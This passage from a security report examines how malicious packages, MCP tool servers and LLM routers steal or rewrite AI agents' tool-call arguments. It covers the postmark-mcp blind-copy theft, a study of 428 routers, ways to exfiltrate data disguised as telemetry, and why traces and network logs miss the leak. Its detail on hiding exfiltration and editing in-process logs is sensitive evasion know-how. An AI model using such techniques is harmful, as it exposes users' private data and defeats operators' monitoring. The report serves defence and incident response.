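A second qualification concerns the word "typically" in the *MalTool* account, which describes what the agent supplies to a tool. Whether anything enforces this depends on where the tool runs. If the parcel tracker is a separate MCP server, the operating system keeps it out of the agent's memory. If it is a Python package that the agent imports, it runs inside the agent's process, and its author can wrap any function there. Hu and colleagues also show that a useful tool can carry malicious code. They embedded such code in 5,727 real tools, which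 existing scanners struggled to tell from clean ones.

Yang and colleagues separate the arguments of a tool call from its execution context, such as credentials and accessible resources. Both kinds of attacker may get the context, for instance by reading the same credential file. The library has an advantage in getting the arguments, but only within its own process. If the shop runs its refund agent and its marketing agent in separate processes, a compromised package in one cannot read the other's calls from memory. It also cannot read what happens inside a remote tool server, except for the results the server returns.

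### Ways out of the network

The attacker still has to get the copied arguments off the machine. Published incidents show several ways to do this, and they require different kinds of network access.

The simplest way to send the arguments out is a separate web request to a server that the attacker controls. The March version of the LiteLLM malware worked this way. According to Okta, which makes login software, it compressed the stolen files into one archive and sent that out. The Mastra malware also used ordinary HTTPS requests. This method works only if the agent's process can connect to an address it has never used before. A firewall with a list of permitted destinations will block the request, but one that filters only by port will let it through, because HTTPS normally uses port 443, which the agent needs to reach the model provider.

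A request can also be disguised as telemetry. In May 2026 attackers took over an npm account and published 637 malicious versions of 317 packages in 22 minutes. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* explains that the malware encrypted stolen credentials and posted them to a web address that resembled that of an OpenTelemetry collector, the server that receives monitoring data. (The November stealer in `agent-framework` similarly used telemetry names.) The server still belonged to the attackers, so the malware needed network access to it, as with any other separate request. The disguise works on people and on rules that identify traffic by its web path. HTTPS hides the path from network equipment unless the organisation decrypts its own traffic, so in many companies the disguise could fool only people who read the code or the application's logs.

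Some tools already send content to outsiders, and malicious code can add a field to what they send. For example, `postmark-mcp` leaked its users' messages by adding a recipient to their emails. The agent contacts the same mail service as before, and that service delivers the extra copy, so the leak needs no new network access. This method works only if the attacker can receive what the tool sends. An extra field in the shop's refund request would reach only the payment company, so the method suits email, chat and file-sharing tools much better than payment tools.

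The last route is through a service that the organisation already permits. Socket, the security company that published Boychenko's analysis, has found malicious packages that sent credentials out through Telegram bots, Discord channels and Gmail. The May malware on npm also sent data out through GitHub. It used stolen GitHub tokens to create public repositories in the victims' accounts and saved the stolen data there. `semantic-types` put each encrypted key in the memo field of a transaction on a Solana test network, through an official Solana address.

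Sending data out through a public service works only if the network allows the service and the attacker can collect the data from it. Which services are allowed varies by machine. A build server can hardly work without GitHub, but a refund agent probably has no use for GitHub and certainly none for Solana, so the shop could block both with little disruption. Using public services also leaves evidence. The repositories in the May attack had names made of words from the novel *Dune*, and SafeDep worked out the pattern, so a company could search for its own data.

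Malicious code can copy arguments without sending them immediately. Hu and colleagues include "local data exfiltration" among the behaviours of malicious tools, where a tool saves the data it receives to a file to be sent later. The copying needs no network access, so a test that runs one tool call and watches for a connection would find nothing.

### How much data leaves

Stolen tool-call arguments can be hard to spot by the size of the outgoing traffic, because they are small and the machine already sends a lot of text.

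Take some illustrative figures. The shop's agents make 2,000 tool calls a day. Each copied call, with its arguments and a little surrounding data, takes up 1.5 KB:

2,000 × 1.5 KB = 3,000 KB, or 3 MB a day

Each tool call also comes out of a request to the model. If the context in that request averages 40 KB, the legitimate traffic is:

2,000 × 40 KB = 80,000 KB, or 80 MB a day

The stolen copies add 3.75% to what the agents already send to the model provider, and average about 35 bytes a second over the day. The true share would be lower, because the 80 MB leaves out the requests that produce replies to customers and the traffic to the payment system, the database and the monitoring service.

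Ordinary changes easily hide a rise of 3 MB. If 10% more customers write in on a Monday, model traffic goes up by 8 MB. If a developer adds 1.5 KB of instructions to the prompt sent with every request, the daily total rises by as much as the theft would add. An alert that fires on a 10% increase would miss the theft and go off on the busy Monday.

Counting connections instead of bytes may not help much. The npm malware from May collected stolen data in memory and sent it in batches of about 100 KB. At that size, a full day of the shop's tool-call arguments would fit in about 30 requests.

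An alert on total traffic volume is most likely to catch a careless thief. Code in the model client could copy the entire context of every request, which would send another 80 MB a day and double the agents' traffic. Most of that would be repetition, since each request contains the conversation so far. A thief who copied only the new messages would send far less.

The shop can notice more if it counts outbound traffic by destination, because 3 MB sent to a server that received nothing last week stands out more than an extra 3 MB in the total. This doesn't help when the malicious code adds a recipient to an email, because the shop's server still sends the message to the mail service only once, and the mail service sends the attacker a full copy. The added address increases the agent's own traffic by only a few dozen bytes.

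## Recorded thefts of tool-call content

The clearest published theft of tool-call arguments is the `postmark-mcp` case, in which an email tool secretly added a recipient to its users' messages. Researchers have also found LLM routers leaking credentials from agents' traffic. Neither case involved a compromised dependency of an orchestration library, though both resemble that kind of attack in some respects.

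### An email tool that copied its own arguments

Postmark, a commercial service that delivers email for other companies' programs, keeps an MCP server on GitHub so that agents can send mail through Postmark. On 15 September 2025, someone outside the company published a copy of that server on npm under the same name, `postmark-mcp`. Postmark says it had not published its own server there, so the name was available.

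The copy worked as expected through version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 came out on 17 September, according to The Hacker News. Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, found one new line in it, which blind-copied outgoing messages to an address the publisher controlled. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) compares 1.0.15 with the later 1.0.18 and shows a second new line, which only directs replies to the sender.

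Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. By Snyk's timeline, this package turned malicious after two days. All the clean versions came out in that time, so the length of the version history was little indication of how long anyone had used the package.

Suppose the shop from the refund example had installed this tool to write to its customers. The model calls `sendEmail` with the customer's address, a subject and a text that mentions her refund, her hospital stay and her sister's account. The MCP server builds a message from those arguments, adds the blind copy and passes it to Postmark with the shop's own credentials. Postmark then delivers the message to the customer and to the thief. In version 1.0.18, whose code Snyk published in full, the arguments map onto the stolen copy like this:

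| Argument of `sendEmail` | What the blind copy contains |
|---|---|
| `to` | The customer's address |
| `subject` | The subject line |
| `textBody`, `htmlBody` | The whole message |
| `from` | The sender's address, or the shop's default if the model gives none |
| `inReplyTo` | The identifier of the earlier message, in the headers |
| `attachmentUrls` | The attached files themselves |

The only other argument, `tag`, is a label for sorting mail. For attachments, the model supplied only a link and the server fetched the file, so the thief got the file itself. The tool's schema had no blind-copy field, so the extra recipient did not come from the model. The server's reply did not include that recipient either, since it gave only the message's identifier, the intended recipient and the subject.

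Version 1.0.18 of the package adds the blind copy only in `sendEmail`, although Koi says the package copied every email. A second tool, `sendEmailWithTemplate`, fills in a message stored at Postmark and does not add the blind copy. A user who sent only templated messages would not have leaked them through that version.

Nobody has published a count of the emails that reached the thief. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, including downloads of the clean versions. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and estimates that the thief would receive 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumes that 20% of those downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation, and that each of these 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls the estimate a "guestimate", and it is probably too high, because one developer may install a package several times and automated scanners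 download packages too.

The publisher deleted the package after Koi made contact, and on 25 September Snyk found that it was no longer on npm. Installations already in use kept blind-copying emails. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public database of malicious software, lists version 1.0.16 and all later versions as affected.

This was theft by a malicious tool that ran in a separate process and could not have read the shop's `issue_refund` calls. The malicious line was in the tool's own code. The package also had five declared dependencies, including Postmark's client library for JavaScript. If an attacker had put the same line in that library, the theft would have been through a compromised dependency and could have affected templated messages and programs with no agent. There is no sign that this happened, and Postmark says the incident did not affect its legitimate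 services.

### The study of 428 routers

A router can read far more than one tool's arguments, because all the traffic between the agent and the model passes through it. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested what routers do with this access. They bought 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. People use these routers to save money or to reach models that are hard to buy where they live.

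Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, sets out the procedure, which was the same for each router:

1. The researchers registered an account and obtained a key.
2. They ran a coding agent through the router inside a sandbox. Its tasks, some of them from the public test TerminalBench 2.0, led to ordinary tool calls such as shell commands, package installations and file changes.
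3. They executed every tool call that came back, while the sandbox watched for network connections, file changes and unusual processes.
4. A separate agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classified each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

The researchers also let planted secrets pass through the routers: AWS canary credentials and the private key to an Ethereum wallet with a little money in it.

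| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote a tool call to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the rewriting until a condition was met | 0 | 2 |
| Led to later use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Drained the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The nine routers that rewrote calls were tampering with arguments, not stealing them. One waited for 50 requests before it started. Another acted only when the agent was running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. A short test would have missed both, and the researchers may have missed other routers whose conditions their tasks never met.

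The 17 routers in the third row are better evidence of theft. Someone used a credential after it had crossed the router, so someone had copied it. The credential may not have been in a tool-call argument, though, because Liu and colleagues counted credentials that crossed the router in any part of the traffic, which also includes prompts and the contents of files. The thief may not have been the operator of the router under test either, because routers often forward requests to other routers. Crosley repeats the paper's example of a reseller that buys from an aggregator, which uses the commercial service OpenRouter. The client configures only the reseller and can't see the others.

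Seventeen is also a minimum, because the researchers could detect copying only when the thief used what they had copied. A login to AWS leaves a record that the account's owner can check, but the use of a copied refund note leaves no such record. The researchers would not have detected a router that saved records of every customer's hospital stay and sold the collection.

None of the 28 paid routers used the planted credentials, but this is weak evidence that paid routers are safer. If they misused credentials at the same rate as free ones, 17 in 400, there would still be about a 30% chance of finding no misuse among 28 routers. The sample also came from the cheap end of the market, and most of the free routers ran on one of two open-source templates. The study did not test OpenRouter, LiteLLM, or the private gateways that large companies use.

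In a smaller test later in the year, reported in *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 services that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They confirmed no malicious insertion in 3,332 responses, though four services returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them. The two studies are compatible, since Wu and colleagues mostly chose services with English websites and ordinary payment methods, and sent them harmless single requests. They also state that their tests can't establish whether a service stores messages.

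### What the decoys received

Liu and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they took the router's position. In one, they leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Strangers used it for 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4, and the researchers could see more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At least one session contained several credentials.

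In the other experiment, the researchers set up decoy relays, simple routers like those resellers run, with deliberately weak security on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 IP addresses, and other people then began using them in their own router chains. Around two billion tokens passed through the decoys. The researchers could read about 13 GB of prompts and responses, which exposed 99 different credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running tool calls without asking its user.

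These sessions belonged to real people who presumably did not know that their agents' traffic was passing through a research project. The researchers kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers, so the content was exposed but not stolen. This is still the study's most direct evidence about tool-call content, because it shows that a less scrupulous owner of the same relays would have had the plaintext of strangers' coding sessions, including tool calls, without altering any messages.

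### Why the client cannot see a copy

A client cannot detect a router that only copies traffic. The client's encrypted connection ends at the router, which decrypts the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. When the router passes the response back, the client receives the same bytes whether or not the router has saved them. The router can also avoid delaying the response by writing its copy to disk afterwards.

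Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign their responses. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool's name, the arguments, the reason the model stopped and a number the client chose for that request. The client would check the signature before running the tool. If a router changed the bank account in the shop's refund call, the client would detect it because the signature would no longer match. According to Crosley's account of the paper, no major provider offered such signatures for tool calls.

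Signing would not stop a router from copying the refund call, because the arguments would still pass through in plaintext and reading them would not invalidate the signature. A signature on the response also would not protect what the client had already sent in the request, including the conversation from which the model took the arguments. To keep the content private, the shop would have to prevent the router's operator from seeing the plaintext.

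### Routers in attested hardware

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, propose a way to do that without any change on the provider's side. Their router, AEGIS, handles plaintext only inside an enclave, a region of the machine that the hardware isolates even from the operating system. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the exact code loaded in the enclave. A request then travels like this:

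1. The operator publishes the source code of the part that runs in the enclave and records the release in a public log.
2. The client's owner reviews the code, builds it and notes the hash of the result. This happens once per release.
3. At the start of a session, a small program on the client's machine asks the enclave for an attestation. If the hash or the connection's certificate doesn't match, the program sends nothing.
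4. If the check succeeds, the enclave receives the request and asks the operator's ordinary software which account to use. The answer can name a provider, but it can't contain a network address.
5. The enclave sends the request unchanged to that provider, at an address fixed in its own code, and returns the response unchanged. The operator learns only what is needed to route and bill the request, such as the number of tokens.

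Xie and colleagues tried four attacks from the router study against an ordinary router and against AEGIS: rewriting a call, swapping a package name, rewriting only under certain conditions, and copying secrets. All four worked on the ordinary router, and AEGIS blocked them all. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, including two milliseconds from the enclave arrangement. A 4 MB request took 183 milliseconds longer. In tests with three real providers, all 100 requests to each succeeded.

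The protection depends on someone reviewing the code. The part that handles plaintext is only 851 lines long, and Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it to test whether coding agents could review it. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. One of the two that Codex missed concerned where the enclave may send a request, which a thief would want to change. The 851 lines also depend on a toolkit, a base image and build tools, which Xie and colleagues leave to the wider community to review. A malicious release of any of these could put a thief's code inside the enclave with a hash that every client accepts.

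Even if the code is not malicious, a router's operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces. Xie and colleagues cite research that reconstructed the text of streamed responses from such data alone, and they consider the operator better placed to do this than an outside eavesdropper. Their design assumes that the enclave hardware is sound and does not address physical attacks or leaks through the processor's own behaviour.

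AEGIS is useful against a dishonest router operator or an attacker who compromises the large part of the router's software that stays outside the enclave. It would not help the shop against a malicious package in its own agent, because the refund call is in plaintext there.

### Earlier thefts from cryptocurrency libraries

Before anyone reported a malicious MCP server, attackers had altered library functions to leak the arguments they received. The leaked argument was usually the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

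On 2 December 2024, nine months before the `postmark-mcp` theft, attackers used a compromised publishing account to release two malicious versions of `@solana/web3.js`. CNCF TAG Security's *Solana Web3.js*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, lists the package at 400,000 downloads a week. The attackers added a function that sent out private keys, and a Datadog researcher quoted by Socket (2024) found calls to it in several legitimate parts of the library that handle keys. The Defiant's *Solana web3.js Library Compromised in Versions 1.95.6 and 1.95.7* names `Keypair.fromSecretKey()`, whose main argument is the secret key, among the affected functions.

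On 8 July 2026 an attacker altered `@injectivelabs/sdk-ts`, a library for the Injective blockchain. Obregoso, Tafani-Dereeper and Salem (2026), in *Not-so-anonymous telemetry*, found a single added call at the top of each of two functions that load a wallet, one from the owner's secret recovery phrase and the other from a private key. The call passed the phrase or key to code disguised as anonymous usage tracking, and the original function then ran as before. The stolen value was sent in a web request header to a server whose name resembled one of Injective's own. The malicious version was available for about 49 minutes.

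The `semantic-types` package wrapped another library's functions and stole their results. The Injective attacker edited the library's functions and stole what callers passed in, which is closer to what a thief would do to a tool dispatcher. But wallet libraries are easier targets than tool dispatchers because the attacker knows which argument holds the key, the key always has a recognisable form, and whoever has it can take the money at once. Tool-call arguments vary between agents, and most are worth nothing until the thief sells them or finds a use for them.

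### Whether one attack has combined the two

The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM comes closest to a theft of tool-call content through a compromised library, because LiteLLM is both a library and a router. Even when a company runs the LiteLLM proxy on its own servers, with no outside operator to trust, a malicious release puts an attacker in the operator's position.

Some accounts of that attack do not clearly distinguish access to tool calls from theft of them. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues treat the attack as a large-scale example of tool-call tampering because the attacker could have rewritten every call that passed through. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* states that the malicious code "had access to every request and response". Neither account describes a stolen or altered tool call. The analyses of the malicious code describe the theft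 of credentials, as does the analysis of the `agent-framework` releases.

As of early December 2026, attackers are known to have stolen tool-call arguments at a tool server and credentials from agents' traffic at routers. They have also controlled libraries that tool calls pass through. No published incident analysis describes a malicious dependency of an orchestration library that copied tool-call arguments.

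That absence is fairly strong evidence about the code inside the malicious releases, since several companies analyzed it line by line. It is weaker evidence about anything the attackers later sent to infected machines, and little evidence about attacks that nobody has noticed. The March theft was discovered because a machine ran out of memory, and the router thefts because someone used a planted key. Code that quietly copied refund notes would not have been discovered in either way.

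## Why ordinary logs do not show the leak

Suppose the shop learns that a package in its refund agent was malicious for one day last month, and checks that day's logs for signs of the theft. Most of the logs will be the same as they would have been without the malicious code. The network logs may have an extra entry, but it won't contain any refund details.

### Seven logs and who writes them

The shop in the example keeps seven kinds of log, more than many companies do. An agent trace records one agent run as a set of spans, each describing one step, such as a tool execution. A DNS log lists requests to translate a name such as `example.com` into a numeric address. A network flow log summarises connections, like an itemised phone bill. A web proxy is a server that relays a company's outgoing web traffic.

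| Log | Who writes it | What it records of a refund | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application log | The shop's own code | Whatever the developer chose, usually that the refund went through | Work that a library does on its own |
| Agent trace | Tracing code in the agent's process | Model requests and tool executions, with their timings | Activity that the tracing code doesn't cover |
| Tool provider's records | The payment company | The refund request, the account that made it and the outcome | Anything the shop's server sends elsewhere |
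| Model provider's records | The company that runs the model | Each request and its size in tokens, sometimes the content | What happens to the arguments after the response arrives |
| DNS log | The server that answers name lookups | The machine, the time and the name | The program that asked, and any data it then sent |
| Network flow log | Network equipment or the cloud platform | Addresses, ports, times and byte counts | Names, content and the program responsible |
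| Web proxy log | The proxy | The machine, the destination's name, the time and the size | The path and content of encrypted requests, unless the proxy decrypts them |

Code in the agent's own process writes the application log and the trace. The malicious package runs in the same process, so it can edit both. It cannot edit the other five logs from there, but each records only the traffic that reaches the system writing it. For example, the payment company receives a normal refund request and cannot tell that a second copy of the values went somewhere else.

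Tool providers' records are more useful when the stolen data passes through the tool itself. Unlike a refund request, an email has a field for the address that receives a copy. Postmark had to receive the thief's address to deliver the blind copies that `postmark-mcp` added, so a victim could reasonably have looked for it in Postmark's delivery records.

Comparing the model provider's traces with a company's own would not reveal the theft, because copying an argument requires no model request and the two sets would still match. The comparison might reveal that someone else is using the company's key, if the provider's traces contained model requests missing from the company's. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic made this comparison easier in October by launching a public beta that sends traces from its platform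 to the monitoring tools a customer already uses.

### What a trace records of a tool call

Of the seven logs, the agent trace describes tool calls in the most detail. Many tracing products follow OpenTelemetry's naming rules, which the project calls semantic conventions. In its April 2026 wording, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives a tool-execution span the name `execute_tool` followed by the name of the tool. The span's kind is `INTERNAL`, which marks work inside the application rather than a request to another service. The conventions list eight attributes:

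| Attribute | Requirement level | Value for the refund call |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | `execute_tool` |
| `error.type` | Conditionally Required, if the operation ended in an error | Absent |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended, if available | `call_7f2` |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | Recommended, if available | `Refund a customer's order` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended | `issue_refund` |
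| `gen_ai.tool.type` | Recommended, if available | `function` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-In | The four arguments, if the shop asks for them |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-In | The payment system's reply, if the shop asks for it |

"Opt-In" means the instrumentation (the code that produces the spans) leaves the attribute out unless the user requests it. The arguments and the result each carry the warning "This attribute may contain sensitive information." None of the eight attributes records what other code received the arguments or what other servers the process contacted during the call.

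OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are still changing. Version 1.41 required span names to include the tool's name, according to the database company Greptime's article *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the AI conventions to a separate repository, and the old page now holds only a notice (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Boyu Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, found no official release in the new repository as of 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, found everything there still marked "Development", which means that attribute names can change. Recording tool-call arguments was still opt-in.

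Sources differ on the name of the setting that turns on content capture. Holloran gives it as `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`, while OpenTelemetry's Python documentation gives `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`. Both list the same four values: `NO_CONTENT` (the default, according to Holloran), `SPAN_ONLY`, `EVENT_ONLY` and `SPAN_AND_EVENT`. An event here is a separate log record, which a company can store apart from the trace. A team that sets a name its software doesn't recognise will get the default without any warning, so it's worth making one test call and checking the span.

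The arguments can also enter a trace through the span for a model request, which has opt-in attributes for the messages sent and received. OpenTelemetry's example of the sent messages includes an earlier tool call with its arguments. If the shop records messages, the refund note appears in the response that requested the refund and again in the next request, which repeats the conversation so far. Switching off `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` alone would leave those copies in place.

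LangSmith and Langfuse, two widely used tracing products, record more than OpenTelemetry does by default. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes both as recording prompts, responses and the tool calls that the framework declares. A shop that uses either product should assume that its traces contain customers' notes until it has checked the settings. If it relies on OpenTelemetry's default instead, it should assume that the notes are absent, which may make an incident harder to investigate.

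Other products also make content capture opt-in. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which checks a model's inputs and outputs, captures content only if the operator has installed the OpenTelemetry package, enabled tracing and separately requested content capture. LiteLLM's *OpenTelemetry v1* describes a span for the raw provider request and response, which also depends on a content setting.

### The same refund, with and without a copy

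In the clean run, the agent calls `issue_refund` and the payment company pays the customer's sister. In the compromised run, a malicious package has wrapped the tool dispatcher. The wrapper passes the call on as usual but also copies the four arguments to a background task, which sends them to `stats.example.net` four seconds later. All the log entries below are invented, and the shop has left content capture off.

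| Log | Clean run | Run with a copy sent out |
|---|---|---|
| Application log | `14:03:07 refund C-20481 ok` | `14:03:07 refund C-20481 ok` |
| Agent trace | `execute_tool issue_refund`, 318 ms, no error | `execute_tool issue_refund`, 318 ms, no error |
| Payment company | Refund of 129.50, accepted | Refund of 129.50, accepted |
| Model provider | Requests at 14:03:05 and 14:03:08 | Requests at 14:03:05 and 14:03:08 |
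| DNS log | `api.payments.example` | `api.payments.example`, then `stats.example.net` at 14:03:11 |
| Network flow log | 10.0.4.17 to 198.51.100.20, port 443, 2.6 KB sent | The same, plus 10.0.4.17 to 203.0.113.77, port 443, 3 KB sent |
| Web proxy log | `api.payments.example:443` | `api.payments.example:443`, then `stats.example.net:443` |

The first four logs are identical. If the shop had recorded the arguments, the trace would contain the bank account and the note in both runs, and would still be identical. The last three logs each gain one entry. (Few networks would produce all three in exactly this form. With a conventional proxy, for instance, a flow log taken next to the agent shows only the proxy's address.)

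The extra entry is harder to spot among the thousands in a real log than in a table with one refund. It records only a machine, a time, a destination and a size, without the call's identifier or the name of the tool or package. The time is weak evidence of which call the entry belongs to, because the shop makes 2,000 tool calls a day, or one every 43 seconds on average. Flow logs often combine traffic over several minutes, and a ten-minute entry would cover about 14 calls.

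Batching makes it even harder to match a flow log entry to a particular call. A 100 KB batch, like those the npm malware of May 2026 sent, would hold about 66 copied refund calls, which the shop takes 48 minutes to make. A single log entry could then cover any or all of the calls in that period, and it would not show whether the package had copied all of them or only those with a bank account.

DNS logs can show that a machine looked up a suspicious name, but the number of lookups is a poor guide to the number of thefts. Machines store the answer to a lookup for a while, so one log entry may represent many later connections, and a program that already has a numeric address doesn't need a lookup.

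An investigator with only these logs could probably establish that the refund machine contacted an unfamiliar server on a certain afternoon. That may be reason enough to shut the agent down, but it doesn't establish that tool-call arguments left the machine, since a credential stealer might produce the same log entry.

### Why the records look normal

The most basic reason is that the refund succeeds. Monitoring systems usually alert people to errors and delays, and the theft causes no error. OpenTelemetry requires `error.type` only when an operation fails, and LiteLLM's proxy writes its "Failed Proxy Server Request" span only after an exception. The copying might add a little time if the malicious wrapper waits for the attacker's server to answer, but that delay would appear in the span only if the wrapper runs inside the function that the tracing code is timing.

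The model also didn't request the copying, and the orchestration library didn't dispatch it as a tool call, so the library has no event to report. Bao and colleagues point out that products such as LangSmith and Langfuse cover only the events a framework exposes. In their example, an attacker persuades an agent to schedule a malicious script. The trace contains the agent's request to install the script, but not the script's later execution or network connection.

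Better instrumentation of the library would not fix this. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that engineers add tracing to a framework by finding places to attach their code and matching each of the framework's operations to a name in the conventions. This produces a list of the operations that the framework's developers intended. LiteLLM's long list includes authentication, routing and database writes, but it would not include a thief's background task. The conventions encourage developers to add spans by hand for tools that automatic instrumentation misses, but developers can do this only for code they know about.

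Tracing web requests can sometimes reveal the leak. The company behind the Pydantic validation package sells Logfire, a monitoring product that can instrument HTTPX, a popular Python package for web requests. With the option `capture_all=True`, it records the headers and body of every request and response. If the malicious package sent its copy through the same instrumented HTTPX, the trace would gain a span showing the thief's server and might contain the stolen note. A request from another web library or a separate process would produce no such span.

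The AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, records a server's address only for the model request itself. It records the address even when input and output recording is off, but removes paths, queries and credentials. The address would help reveal that someone had redirected the agent's model traffic to an unfamiliar router. It wouldn't show what lies behind the router, or any second connection made alongside the model request.

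Even a span that should expose the theft may be missing or wrong, because the tracing code runs in the same process as the malicious package. The package can replace a logging function just as it replaces the dispatcher. OpenTelemetry's design also lets an application register a hook that receives each model request's instructions, inputs and outputs along with the span. The conventions say this hook should be able to modify all of them before the instrumentation records anything. Companies need this to remove private data, but any code in the process could use the same access to remove other parts of the record.

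Sending log entries to another server immediately protects the entries already sent, but a compromised process can still write false ones afterwards. A thief has little reason to falsify entries when an accurate trace of the refund shows nothing wrong. Tampering matters more if the shop traces web requests, because an accurate trace might then include the attacker's server.

Logs written outside the process are safe from this kind of editing, but encryption limits what they contain. The background task uses HTTPS, so the flow log records only the size of what it sent, and the proxy records only the server's name. A proxy that decrypts traffic could read the four arguments in the request, but it would also read every customer conversation sent to the model provider, which a company may not want its network team to see. Kernel-level monitoring can capture the text before encryption, without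 a proxy.

Finally, legitimate monitoring software sends similar data in a similar way. OpenTelemetry's Python tools include a hook that uploads prompts and responses to a folder or to cloud storage. By default, the hook queues up to 20 uploads and drops new ones when the queue is full. If it fails, the tools log the error without passing it to the application. A company that uses the hook with cloud storage will therefore routinely have background connections that carry customers' text to an outside server.

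A legitimate upload differs from theft in who owns the destination and whether the shop agreed to the upload. A flow log records neither. To check `stats.example.net`, an analyst could ask the team which monitoring services it uses, but the team may not be sure, because the developer who set up the agent may have turned on a service that nobody else remembers.

### What recording the arguments would add

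Recording the arguments helps show what was exposed after a theft is discovered, though it doesn't reveal the theft itself. Suppose the shop knows that the malicious package ran for one day, during which the agent made 2,000 tool calls. By default, the trace lists the name and time of each call, and the payment company's records contain the amounts and accounts. Neither includes the notes, so the shop can't tell which customers to warn about a leaked hospital stay. If the arguments had been recorded, someone could read the 2,000 notes and identify those customers.

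The shop also has to know which calls ran on the bad build. OpenTelemetry's conventions include an attribute for the agent's version, `gen_ai.agent.version`, on the span that covers a whole agent run, with example values such as `1.0.0` and a date. The shop can pick out the affected calls if it changes this value at every rebuild, even when its own code is the same, and keeps a list of the packages in each build. If it changes the value only when it edits its own code, a clean build and a malicious one will carry the same version. The attribute contains no customer data, so logging it poses much less privacy risk than logging the arguments.

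Storing the arguments in traces creates a second place to steal them from. A 90-day archive of refund calls would hold 180,000 calls, or 270 MB at 1.5 KB per call, while a malicious package that ran in the agent for one day would copy 2,000. Holloran suspects that a tracing vendor's access controls are looser than those of a company's own database, and Greptime notes that anyone who can view the traces can read content stored in them. A malicious package may also find the tracing service's key in the agent's environment variables, where several of the 2026 stealers looked. If that key can read traces as well as write them, a one-day compromise exposes all 90 days of calls.

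OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle the content of model requests, and companies face the same choice for tool-call arguments. The first, which is the default, is to record none of it. The second is to record the content on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to test environments and other cases where volume is manageable and privacy law either doesn't apply or permits the storage. The third is to keep the content in a separate store and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems that handle sensitive data, because the separate store can have its own access rules. According to Greptime, most teams end up doing this in production.

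For the refund agent, separate storage looks like the best of the three. The shop could let the agent add files to the store but not read them, and could delete each file after a few weeks. A malicious package could still copy new arguments as they passed through, but it could not use the agent's permissions to fetch the old ones. Someone would still have to maintain the store and decide who may open it.

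The shop can keep less data by storing a hash of each refund note in its traces instead of the note itself. A hash function turns a value into a fixed-length string that looks random, and the same value always gives the same string. If a file of stolen refund notes later turns up for sale, the shop can hash each note and look for matches in its traces. A match is good evidence that the note went through the shop's agent, although it doesn't show how the thief got it. The method fails if the thief has changed even one character of the note, and the shop cannot turn the hashes back into a list of customers to warn.

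Short values also need more protection than a plain hash gives. The customer number `C-20481` has five digits, so an ordinary laptop can hash all 100,000 possibilities in about a second and find the match. A keyed hash mixes in a secret, and a thief without that secret can't test guesses. The key protects against a thief who can access only the trace archive. It doesn't stop a malicious package in the same process as the hashing code, because that package could take the key or read the customer number directly.

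Redaction removes or masks values before the instrumentation records them. It works well for arguments with predictable content. The schema labels the bank account, so a rule can mask all but the last four digits. The note is much harder to redact. A filter can search it for account numbers and email addresses, but "in hospital until the 14th" has no fixed pattern. Dropping the whole note is safer, but it removes the field the shop would most want to read after a leak.

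The shop doesn't have to treat all four arguments alike. One workable division would be:

| Argument | What the trace keeps | What the shop can establish later |
|---|---|---|
| `customer_number` | The value itself | Whose refund it was, by way of the customer database |
| `bank_account` | A keyed hash | Whether an account number in a leaked file went through this call |
| `amount` | The value itself | Which entry in the payment company's records belongs to the call |
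| `note` | A reference to a separate store that deletes its files after 30 days | What the customer had disclosed, if the leak comes to light in time |

Thirty days may be too short a time to keep the notes. Investigators examined an archive from LiteLLM's March compromise only in August, and by then the notes would have been gone. Keeping notes longer leaves more of them for someone else to steal, and the right length depends on how quickly the shop expects to hear about a compromised package. The division also fails if the shop applies it only to the tool span and leaves message recording on, because the span for the next model request would then contain all four arguments in full.

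## Detecting the leak from outside the process

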